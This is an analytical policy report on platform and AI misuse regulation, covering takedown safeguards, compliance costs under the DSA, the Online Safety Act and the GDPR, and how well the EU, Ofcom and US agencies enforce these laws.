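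The DMCA's penalty for false notices has barely worked, as described earlier. The DSA instead requires platforms to suspend people who repeatedly send plainly unfounded notices. Goldman and Schwemer explain on Verfassungsblog that regulators can also withdraw "trusted flagger" status, which gives expert bodies' reports priority, from bodies that make too many errors. Controlling who may send notices seems to matter. YouTube judged more than 6% of the requests made through its open web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other tools, according to an article reproduced on chat.macaw.me.

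Under the formula, a more direct remedy would be to make wrongful removal cost the company an extra amount W, which raises the threshold to (V + W)/(V + W + F). With V = 1, F = 9 and W = 8, the threshold is 50%, so the company deletes only what it thinks is more likely illegal than not. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a version of this in a laboratory experiment. Writers paid a deposit to take a removal to an outside body, and the platform had to refund it if they won. Correct decisions rose significantly, and writers contested more removals. Under the DSA, platforms also pay the outside dispute body's fee when they lose, but the body's decisions do not bind them.

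| Safeguard | Record under platform laws | AI misuse rules that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal by the affected user | Failed as a DMCA counter-notice; about 30% of DSA complaints succeed | None for refused requests |
| Reasons for the decision | Billions issued under the DSA, nearly all citing house rules | None |
| Penalty for false notices | Ineffective under the DMCA; the DSA's suspensions are too new to judge | None |
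| Cost to the company for wrongful removal | Raised accuracy in a laboratory experiment | None |

The missing safeguards matter most for the US Take It Down Act. Anyone who can pass for the person in a picture will be able to have it removed, and given the DMCA record, some abuse is close to certain. The amount is harder to predict because moderators can recognise an intimate image more easily than a copyright infringement. Private companies can add safeguards voluntarily. YouTube, for example, added four grounds on which uploaders may dispute claims that a video uses an AI imitation of someone (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*).

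The EU's nudification ban will probably lead AI tools to refuse some lawful images, a forecast that experience with the DMCA supports with moderate confidence. Both rules give companies an incentive to block too much, but a developer has more reason to avoid refusing its paying users than a search engine has to keep a single link. The ban gives people no right to appeal a refusal. The DSA will seldom help them, because it grants appeals against online platforms, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Europeans therefore have fewer rights when ChatGPT refuses an innocent request than when Instagram removes a holiday photograph.

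## What compliance cost and who paid

Platform laws cost companies money through staff and systems, fees to the regulator, lost users or features, and withdrawal from a market. Large platforms have paid most of the money. Most of the services known to have shut down or blocked British users were small, and many were hobby forums run by volunteers.

### Staff and systems

The fullest estimate comes from *The Online Safety Act*, the British government's impact assessment of the law (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024). It puts the cost at £2.97 billion over ten years, within a range of £2.16 billion to £3.85 billion. Extra content moderation makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost, risk assessments about 1%, and transparency reports even less. Moderation costs more because the work grows with the number of posts, whereas a company writes a risk assessment once and then updates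 it.

The department calls its figures largely illustrative. It calculated them before Ofcom had finished the codes that tell companies what to do, and most of the platforms it consulted could not estimate the cost of duties they had not seen. The total may be too low because it leaves out fines, lost innovation and the cost of reporting child abuse material. It also includes only £18 million to £92 million for age checks, the change that services ended up making most often. But the total may be too high because fewer firms meet the thresholds the government later set for the heaviest duties than the department had assumed.

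The department also calculated that the law would cover its cost if it reduced a selection of online harms, valued at £254 billion over the decade, by about 1.3%. That threshold is low partly because the selection includes modern slavery and drug sales, and nobody knows whether duties on websites reduce those crimes at all.

Ofcom has since surveyed companies about their costs. Its *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026) questioned employees of 125 services between February and April 2026. About 44% said their service had made changes because of the Act. Of those, about a third described the costs as high or very high, where "very high" meant a threat to the organisation's survival, and between 20% and 29% called them low or very low. One business reported paying $30,000 to $50,000 to connect outside software, then $5,000 to $10,000 a month to use it.

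A third of that group is fewer than 20 services, and Ofcom warns that the sample is not representative. Services that had already closed could not answer, and the interviewers found respondents through LinkedIn, where a volunteer who runs a village forum is unlikely to appear. Both problems probably make the Act look easier to survive than it was. But respondents may have exaggerated their costs in the hope that Ofcom would relax the rules.

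There is less evidence on the DSA because large platforms do not usually list DSA compliance separately in their annual accounts. Their total spending on safety is a poor substitute. The British assessment cites research by the consultants EY, which found that video platforms spent from a few hundred pounds to more than £1.5 billion a year on protecting users. Much of that spending came before the law, so only the increase since then is a cost of compliance.

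Companies also have a reason to overstate the burden in court. Meta, TikTok and X argued that Ofcom was demanding too much data about their moderation, but they lost on 30 October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog* (2026). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the court ruled they had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome.

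### Fees paid to the regulator

Supervisory fees are the most reliable cost figures because regulators publish them. The European Commission charged the largest services €58.2 million in 2024, according to Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*. That averages about €2.3 million for each of the 25 platforms designated at the time, though the bills vary. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that supervision in 2025, which those fees were meant to cover, cost only €42.6 million, partly because the Commission hired staff later than planned. The Commission will count the €15.7 million surplus towards its 2027 budget. In 2025, it charged €54.8 million for work in 2026.

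The law caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta has complained that profitable companies end up paying for the others. As of March 2026, eleven court cases over the fees were pending, brought by companies including Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon and Zalando.

Britain instead bases its fees on revenue. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains that a provider pays if its worldwide revenue from regulated services reaches £250 million, unless its British revenue is below £10 million. Just over 40 providers notified Ofcom for the first year and received invoices in October 2026. Their fees fund the supervision of more than 100,000 services. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, a letter she wrote as the responsible minister, Kendall (2025) said the threshold spares small services the burden.

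Ofcom had told companies to expect a rate of 0.02% to 0.03% of qualifying revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. A company at the threshold would pay £50,000 to £75,000 a year, and one with £10 billion in qualifying revenue would pay £2 million to £3 million. The government's forecast of the total has risen. Iptegrity's *2 billion cost to British businesses for Online Safety Bill* (2022) gives the 2021 estimate as £346.7 million over ten years, and the final assessment puts it at £539 million.

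Meta has gone to the High Court to challenge the use of worldwide revenue, and the court heard the case in October 2026. Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*). The fee is probably a minor part of Meta's concern. The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court* points out that the same revenue figure sets the maximum fine, which is 10% of that revenue and more than 300 times the expected fee.

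### Lost users and features

Pornography sites have lost many visitors because of age checks. Pornhub said its British traffic fell by 77% after it introduced them (BBC, *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*). Ofcom put the fall across pornography sites at about a third (Digital Watch, *Pornhub to block new UK users over tougher age-check rules*).

Both figures can be right. A site that checks ages loses visitors to sites that do not, so the most compliant companies lose the most visitors, while the market as a whole shrinks less. Some British users also hide their location with a VPN, so they are counted as foreign and both figures are exaggerated. Pornhub has an interest in a large figure because it wants phones and computers to check ages instead of websites. Some of the lost visitors were children, whom the law was meant to keep out.

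Other services dropped features. According to Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the wiki host Miraheze switched off functions that let users contact one another privately. One company in Ofcom's survey could not afford the extra moderation, so it moved its user forum to Facebook, whose owner is one of the law's main targets.

### Services that left Britain

The closures came in two groups, small community sites in early 2025 and high-risk sites under pressure from Ofcom since then.

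The campaign website Blocked lists 15 services in *Online Safety Act - shutdowns and site blocks*, 14 as shutting down and one as blocking British users. All were reported in March 2025, when the duties on illegal content took effect. They include forums for hamster owners, single fathers and supporters of Sunderland's football club. The cycling forum LFGSS said compliance was effectively impossible, according to Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum*. Attenborough (2025), writing for the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, puts the number of closures and blocks at "dozens" in *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws*.

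These counts need care because campaigners against the Act collected them and some of the announced closures did not last. The hamster forum reopened after two months, according to Archive Team. One entry is for a Wrexham football fansite that had stopped accepting new members. Small forums close all the time, and the lists don't compare these closures with those in an ordinary year.

The Act's demands on such a forum were modest. The government's assessment suggested that the smallest and least risky services might need only to provide a contact email address for complaints. But a volunteer who reads that the maximum fine is £18 million, and who cannot afford a lawyer to explain how unlikely such a fine is, may reasonably close the site. For volunteers, the main burden was probably uncertainty about their own liability. Nearly half of the respondents to Ofcom's survey found the requirements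 difficult to understand.

The high-risk sites, by contrast, left after Ofcom contacted, investigated or fined them. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reports that seven sites blocked British users after its staff contacted them, five devoted to graphic violence and two to suicide. Two others introduced age checks. Bristows' *Ofcom publishes update on 11 investigations under the Online Safety Act* reports that four file-sharing services also blocked British users during investigations. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* adds two pornography sites that did so after Ofcom fined them, one £730,000 and the other £80,000, which brings the total to at least 13. Reed Smith also reports that "several" of 25 services Ofcom approached about intimate images blocked British users.

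Ofcom accepts geoblocking, in which a site blocks British users, as a way to protect them, and companies can also use it to avoid penalties. Britain benefits when a suicide site leaves but not when a hamster forum does, so the number of departures is a poor measure of the law's burden.

### What economists found about the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whatever its size. It therefore shows what can happen when a law has no size threshold, and economists have measured its effects far better than those of any platform law.

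*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It finds that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and that the entry of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, it also estimates that the law would reduce the benefit to users by about a third in the long run. The study compares one worldwide store before and after the law, with no unaffected region as a control, so other changes at Google in 2018 could explain part of the result. App stores hold many abandoned apps, so the fall in new apps is probably a more serious loss than the disappearance of existing ones.

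Investment also fell. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) uses difference-in-differences to compare venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The comparison covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

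*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, recorded which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration, measured by an index based on the squares of market shares, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

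Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied companies in 61 countries in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022). Companies that sold to the EU lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales relative to less exposed ones. Small technology companies lost nearly twice the average percentage of their profits, while the largest technology firms were hardly affected.

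The studies agree that small firms lost more, but their estimates apply only partly to platform and AI misuse laws. The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which many apps and websites sold or used for advertising, so it cut their income as well as adding paperwork. A law against sexual deepfakes doesn't reduce the income of a company that never sold them. The heavier burden on small firms is more likely to recur than the lost income, because understanding a law costs about as much for a company of five as for one of 5,000.

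### How laws spare small firms

The DSA sets two size thresholds. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from most of the duties on online platforms, such as running an appeals system, though they must still accept notices and explain removals. The most expensive duties apply to very large services, those with at least 45 million users. Besides the risk assessments and audits, these services must give researchers access to data and set up an internal compliance function (Slaughter and May, 2026). The Commission had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026. A service can also drop below the upper threshold, as the pornography site Stripchat did in 2025.

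Britain bases platforms' duties mainly on risk. Every user-to-user service, however small, must assess the risk of illegal content and handle complaints, but what else it must do depends on its size, its users and the risks it finds. Only services in special categories must publish transparency reports, and only those in the top category must assess their effects on free expression and privacy.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both concentrate on large developers, which SB 53 identifies by computing power and revenue. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy for a model's capability, and its threshold of $500 million in annual revenue is a proxy for the developer's ability to pay for compliance. If compliance required ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, they would cost 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 60% for a company with $5 million in revenue.

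### A small AI firm and a large one

A hypothetical ten-person company with $2 million in yearly sales runs an image-editing app built on someone else's open-weight model, and users can post their pictures in a public gallery. A hypothetical chatbot developer, by comparison, earns $20 billion a year, has 100 million monthly EU users and trains its own models with more than 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Small image app | Large chatbot developer |
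|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No duties, because it trains no frontier model | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports; also registration and fees in New York |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None, unless it retrains the model on a large scale | Documentation, testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| EU nudification ban | Safeguards against sexual fakes; maximum fine $140,000 | Same safeguards; maximum fine $1.4 billion |
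| Digital Services Act | Notice channel and reasons for removals from the gallery | Yearly risk assessment and audit, if the Commission designates the chatbot, as it did ChatGPT |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risk assessments, complaints and removal of illegal images; maximum fine £18 million | Similar duties if the chatbot searches the web or lets users share content; maximum fine 10% of worldwide revenue |
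| Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours, if the gallery is the app's main purpose | Probably none for private chats; the same duty for a separate sharing app |

The large company faces many more duties but can easily afford them. If half of its revenue counted towards the British fee, it would pay $2 million to $3 million a year, and if it made a loss, it would owe no DSA fee.

The small company might need moderation software for its gallery. At the prices one business gave Ofcom, the software would cost $90,000 to $170,000 in the first year, or 4.5% to 8.5% of the company's sales. The same amount would be less than 0.001% of the large company's revenue. The small company could avoid most of this by closing the gallery, which would end its DSA and British duties, but the nudification ban would still apply.

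The EU ban lowers the maximum fine for a small firm, whereas the British maximum is more than ten times this company's yearly sales. Ofcom would be very unlikely to impose that maximum, but the hobby forums closed while subject to the same rule.

### Whether thresholds miss the dangerous firms

Critics of size thresholds argue that they put duties on the firms best able to pay, while criminals often prefer other firms' products. A large developer employs safety staff and has a reputation to protect, whereas the operator of a nudification app has neither and may earn its living from misuse. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little computing power, so whoever does it stays far below 10^26 operations. The computing threshold also becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.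 Ofcom's record supports part of this argument, since it needed a special taskforce for "small but risky" services, and some of the worst sites it dealt with were little known.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the frontier laws are meant to prevent disasters such as biological attacks, and that the most capable models, which cost the most to train, are the most likely to make such attacks easier. Most small companies build on a large developer's model, so the developer's safeguards protect their users too. Rules against common kinds of misuse, such as the nudification ban and the Take It Down Act, have no size threshold. Defenders can also point to the British forums as an example of what happens when every small service must assess its own risks.

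The reply is convincing for hosted models but weaker for open-weight ones, because people can remove the safeguards after release. An open-weight developer with a lot of computing power but little revenue would also escape the heaviest duties in SB 53. For everyday misuse, the best approach is probably a narrow ban that applies to firms of every size, with a fine they can understand and a short official explanation of what they must do. A broad duty to assess risks covers dangerous small sites, but it also frightens the operators of many harmless ones.

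### Cost data on AI rules

There is still little data on what it costs to comply with the AI misuse rules. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that making a typical €170,000 high-risk system comply would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. That estimate is for products such as hiring software, for which the EU has postponed the duties, and excludes the duties on general-purpose models and the nudification ban, which is only days old.

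Judging by the platform record, SB 53 and the RAISE Act will probably cost the companies they cover little. Both apply to a handful of very large companies and mostly require the kind of documents that make up about 1% of the British cost estimate. This forecast is fairly reliable for the paperwork but less so for the testing behind it, because checking whether a model could help with a biological attack requires scarce specialists and has no equivalent in platform law.

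The nudification ban will probably cost more relative to sales, because it requires working safeguards and the small image app cannot spread their cost over millions of customers. Some small firms will probably block EU users, as American news publishers did when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Two months later, more than 1,000 of their sites were still unavailable in Europe. The Take It Down Act may lead some small American forums to stop accepting pictures, though its single duty is much easier to understand than the Online Safety Act's requirements. Confidence in both forecasts is moderate.

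Better cost figures should follow soon. ChatGPT must meet the DSA's heaviest duties by January 2027, so its first audit and fee will show part of what platform law costs an AI company. New York's fees on frontier developers should show what it costs a state to supervise them.

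## Whether regulators could enforce

Ofcom has collected less than 2% of the money it has fined companies under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission has imposed far larger fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and X, the first company to receive one, paid in full. Most of the difference comes from the choice of target. Ofcom began with small foreign websites that own nothing in Britain, while the Commission supervises companies that earn a great deal in the EU and want to keep doing so. AI developers include both kinds of company.

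### Ofcom's unpaid fines

In a letter of 6 October 2026 headed *Online Safety Act*, Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000. Ofcom had therefore collected from 18% of the providers but received less than 2% of the money, because the two that paid owed much less than the others.

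The share of fines collected had barely changed in months. Hoddinott and Storey, reporters at the radio station LBC, had earlier found that one of six companies had paid, and that Ofcom had recovered £55,000 of more than £3 million, or about 1.8%. Some of the newer fines may not have been due by October, but leaving out the two large ones from July and September raises the share only to about 2.4%.

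Ofcom was slow to publish these figures. In its June reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), it withheld the total collected. In August, it refused a second request, citing a law against disclosing information about particular businesses. But it disclosed that by the end of June it had fined nine companies a total of £6.1 million, before daily penalties. These companies either had no base in Britain or did not state where they were.

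Those nine companies owe most of the debt, and Griffiths explained why such debts are hard to collect. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom must find the people behind the site and their property abroad, often with help from foreign police or private specialists. It must then serve papers on a named person and hope that a foreign court recognises the British judgment. To avoid enforcement, some operators have incorporated in places where company registers reveal little. For a fine of £50,000, the search could easily cost more than the debt.

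The 1.9% figure therefore describes the companies Ofcom pursued first and would be a poor estimate of what Ofcom could collect from Meta or Google. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay, since they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize. Ofcom is moving towards bigger targets. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into the age checks of Aylo, the company behind Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026).

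A gap in the Online Safety Act makes it even less risky for sites not to pay. Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures only while a site is breaking its duties. Once the site complies or blocks British users, Ofcom can't use these measures to make it pay what it already owes.

Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million on 3 December 2025 for inadequate age checks and £50,000 for ignoring a request for information (*Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance*, 2025). Some of the sites had no checks, and others accepted an uploaded photograph, which a child could take from anywhere. Ofcom also charged £1,000 for each further day without proper checks. This charge stopped at £8,000, so AVS must have fixed all 18 sites within about a fortnight of the decision. By March 2026 AVS had still not paid the original fines. It had more reason to add the checks,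 which removed the threat of a court order, than to pay the fines, which would have gained it almost nothing.

### The powers Ofcom wants

Griffiths asked the committee to consider five changes. One would let a court order business disruption measures in advance against a site that has blocked British users or gone offline but could easily return. Another would let a court order them because a company has not paid a fine.

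Two more changes would speed up the court process. To get an interim order, Ofcom must show that a breach is likely, which in practice takes almost as much evidence as a full order. It suggests that grounds for suspicion should be enough in urgent cases with a risk of serious harm. It also wants the law to confirm that courts may issue "dynamic" orders, which extend to copies of a site at new addresses without another hearing. Finally, Ofcom suggests that it should be able to demand urgent action from a service directly, within limits, because even an improved court process would be slow.

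The power to act on unpaid fines would work best against a company like AVS, which still serves British visitors and owes money. It would have little effect on a site that has already left the British market, because the site has no British income to cut off. The power might even encourage debtors to leave.

The weaker test for interim orders is the riskier request, because a court could cut off a lawful service on suspicion. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), the British internet lawyer Graham Smith warns against handing Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel" and argues that companies and their users must be able to predict what the law requires. He also thinks repeated repairs may fail because the Act's foundations are faulty, and that Parliament may then swing between flexible and prescriptive rules.

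### Sites that complied without paying

Collection rates understate Ofcom's influence, because many services changed their practices before they were fined or without paying their fines. By December 2025, more than half of Britain's 100 most popular adult services had introduced age checks since the duty to do so began in July, according to LBC. By then, Ofcom had opened investigations into 92 services and fined three companies. There is no comparison group, but the law is the most likely cause, because so many competing sites had no commercial reason to turn away visitors in the same few months.

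Enforcement also changed how some services handle child sexual abuse images. SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* reports that two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, introduced perceptual hash-matching after Ofcom raised concerns. This technique compares new uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and the fingerprints survive small edits. Ofcom then closed both matters without a fine. This is a better outcome than a service leaving the UK, because it protects people in every country where the services operate.

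Other companies blocked British users. Ofcom (2026) fined the operator of the pornography site Fapello £630,000 in July 2026, after the site had blocked them in response to the investigation. Xgroovy, which received a £730,000 fine in September, first added age checks and then blocked British users too. Ofcom had told companies in 2025 that sites that block Britain stay on its watchlist, but the watchlist can't stop British visitors who disguise their location.

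A rough calculation shows why a site might ignore the law. Suppose it would lose 77% of its British visitors by adding age checks, as Pornhub says it did, and all of them under a court order. If it cared only about British traffic, it would add checks only if it thought an order was more than 77% likely. A £1 million fine would hardly change this, because at Ofcom's collection rate the operator would expect to pay about £19,000. Many large sites did comply, so other pressures must have mattered, perhaps including payment companies, advertisers and similar laws elsewhere.

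This evidence partly supports the argument that the enforcer matters more than the text of the law, because sites responded to a regulator that was visibly opening cases. But most of the popular adult services that complied did so before Ofcom had fined them, possibly because the rule was clear. An official can find out whether a site has an effective age check by visiting it.

### The Commission's cases

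The Commission's three fines under the DSA total €870 million. Ofcom's fines since 2025 total less than a tenth of the first of those three fines.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Decision | Time taken | Fine | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 718 days | €120 million | Misleading "blue checkmark", poor archive of advertisements, obstacles to researchers |
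| Temu | 31 October 2024 | May 2026 | About 19 months | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 858 days | €550 million | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |

Ofcom's case against AVS took 126 days, less than a fifth of the time the European Commission's case against X took. The Commission's cases were harder because officials had to judge a company's systems and analysis, and each company could read the file and reply before any decision. The dates for X come from *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026), and those for AliExpress come from Cyprus Mail (2026) and *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026).

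A fine does not end a case either. After the Commission fined X, the company had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two failures (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan and gave the company six months to carry it out under an independent audit (The Star, 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*). Users may therefore wait until January 2027 for changes in a case that began in December 2023. The Commission's wider investigation of X, into illegal content and manipulation, was still open when it imposed the fine.

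X paid its €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act. A Commission spokesman confirmed the payment in March 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). X could have provided a financial guarantee instead while it fought the decision in court. The payment is the strongest evidence that a company's location and revenue matter more than its goodwill, because few companies have been as hostile to their regulator. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X responded to the fine by calling for the abolition of the EU.

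The courts have not yet ruled on whether the fines are lawful. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings filed three separate challenges at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026. AliExpress called its own fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to DW. A ruling against the Commission's method of calculating fines would weaken all three decisions and probably make the Commission more cautious about the next one.

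The Commission can settle faster through commitments. In August 2024, 105 days after the Commission opened its case, TikTok promised to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. AliExpress made commitments on content moderation, complaints, advertising and the tracing of sellers in June 2025, according to Retail Insight Network, and the Commission fined it a year later for failures the commitments did not cover. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that Meta escaped a fine over reporting and appeals by promising to simplify both. Three days later, on 3 December 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, in a case open since April 2024.

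When a case settles, nobody rules on what the law required. Other companies learn what one competitor promised, which helps them less than a reasoned decision would. But when users need a change soon, a binding promise after four months is more useful than a fine after two years.

In November the EU told TikTok to change its recommendation feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission also issued another preliminary finding against Temu, this time over its measures to keep illegal goods off the site (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

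Future fines may be higher. The Commission reduced the AliExpress penalty partly because the DSA was new, and that reason will weaken as the law ages.

### Germany's fines and the home-state rule

Germany's two best-known fines under NetzDG were far below the €50 million maximum, and both punished procedural failures. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million because its first report left out many of the complaints it received. In October 2022 the office fined Telegram €5.125 million for having no proper channel for complaints and naming nobody in Germany to receive legal papers. After failing to deliver letters to Telegram in Dubai, officials published the notices in Germany's official gazette. Ofcom now faces the same difficulty with several of the providers that owe it fines.

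German officials faced a legal obstacle with companies inside the EU too. Under the EU's country-of-origin principle, an online service answers mainly to the member state where it has its European base, which for most of the large American platforms is Ireland. Austria passed a law modeled on NetzDG, and Google, Meta and TikTok challenged it. In November 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't impose general duties of this kind on services established in another. The reasoning also undermined NetzDG, which Germany repealed six months later.

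The DSA keeps the home-state rule for services below the Commission's top tier. A company outside the EU must name a legal representative in a member state, and that state supervises it. If the company names nobody, any member state may act. The rule spares companies from dealing with 27 different regulators, but a weak regulator in one country can leave people in the other 26 unprotected.

Some national regulators were weak or missing. Member states had to appoint a coordinator for the DSA by 17 February 2024. In May 2025, according to eucrim, the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to court for failing to implement the Act properly, and warned Bulgaria, which had not appointed a coordinator. National regulators still matter in the largest cases because they pass on evidence. ACM, the Dutch regulator, shared users' complaints about AliExpress with the Commission and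 asked people to keep sending them.

### Staff and money

In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, tells MPs that Ofcom has added 450 people for online safety. Ofcom has more than 100,000 services to supervise, so that is one employee for about every 220 services. Cheshire thinks Ofcom is about the right size overall, but he is asking for more resources, especially for Britain's planned ban on social media for under-16s.

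Cheshire says Ofcom's staff spent a year and a half writing codes early on, because Ofcom cannot measure a company's response until a code exists. Smith thinks this delay was inevitable because the Act made Ofcom consult on dozens of documents, gather evidence and respect human rights law. Parliament could have written narrower duties itself and let Ofcom start enforcing sooner, as it partly did with the duty on age checks.

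Companies can also spend far more than regulators on a single dispute. Cheshire told MPs that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that two Ofcom lawyers were in court that week facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. Ofcom won that case, which was about its demands for moderation data, ten days later. Having fewer lawyers didn't stop Ofcom from winning, but three lawsuits take time from staff who could be opening cases.

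Supervisory fees pay for the Commission's work, so in 2025 it was mainly short of staff rather than money. X's fine alone was nearly three times the cost of supervision that year, but fines go to the EU's general budget, so they do not fund further enforcement.

### Pressure from Washington

The American government has treated European platform laws as an attack on American companies and on free speech, and it criticised the fine on X. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened measures against European service companies, and the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely linked with the DSA, and the two heads of HateAid. The website 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington when Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025.

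In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign laws could break American law. He named the DSA and the Online Safety Act. A company that wants one worldwide policy could therefore face legal risk in the United States for complying with EU law.

It is hard to tell how much this pressure has changed European decisions. Chinese-owned marketplaces received €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines, which fits the suspicion that the Commission prefers to fine companies without a powerful ally. But selling unsafe toys is also easier to prove, and less contested, than mishandling speech. The pressure has not stopped enforcement, since the Commission fined X despite the threats and issued a finding against Meta in December, a year into the dispute. It may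 have delayed cases or reduced fines, but only internal documents could show that.

### Three AI enforcers

The EU, California and the US federal government have given the job of enforcing AI misuse rules to very different bodies.

| | EU AI Office | California's authorities | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | AI Act duties on general-purpose models, and the nudification ban for some systems | SB 53 | Removal duty in the Take It Down Act |
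| Staff | About 85 in late 2024, many on other work | Existing staff of the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | Somewhat more than 1,000 for all consumer and competition work |
| Ways to get information | Demand documents, test models, inspect source code | Incident reports, whistleblowers, subpoenas | Complaints from victims, legal demands for documents |
| Possible orders | Reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model | Penalties, through a court | Penalties and injunctions, through a court |
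| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover under the model rules | $1 million per violation | About $53,000 per violation |

The AI Office has the strongest powers and the greatest need for scarce experts. California relies on what developers tell it, so it needs fewer people. But an attorney general who can't test a model will struggle to show that a company's safety framework was false unless an employee comes forward, and SB 53 protects some employees who do.

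Fines under SB 53 are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas the EU maximum for the same company would be $600 million. The FTC's fine is smaller still, but it applies to each violation, so a site that ignored 1,000 valid requests to remove intimate images could in theory owe $53 million.

Political change can alter the FTC's approach faster than changes in its budget can. In 2024 the agency issued an order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose users could generate fake customer reviews, and treated supplying the tool as unlawful. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set that order aside. This reversal is better evidence of how the FTC will enforce the Take It Down Act than the agency's long history of policing websites. But the Act has support in both parties and concerns sexual images,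 so the FTC is less likely to neglect it than a rule about writing tools.

### Which AI companies a regulator can reach

Large developers that sell access to their own models are the easiest to enforce against, because they have offices, bank accounts, business customers and, in many cases, data centres in the places that regulate them. They also have the most to lose from an order to withdraw a model. X's payment suggests such a company will pay even while it sues, and Ofcom's usual method of collecting through the courts and bailiffs would work on it.

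A company's nationality matters less to enforcement than its local revenue. Temu and AliExpress are Chinese businesses, and the Commission could fine them because they sell to millions of Europeans. A Chinese AI developer that sells subscriptions in the EU could be fined in the same way, but one that publishes a model's weights for free and has no EU sales has little there for a regulator to seize.

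Being based in the United States can protect a company from European regulators as well as being based offshore. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition search engine from photographs it gathered online. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it roughly €95 million in total but have struggled to collect. Clearview has no European office and has disputed that European law applies to it. The Dutch authority said it would look at whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

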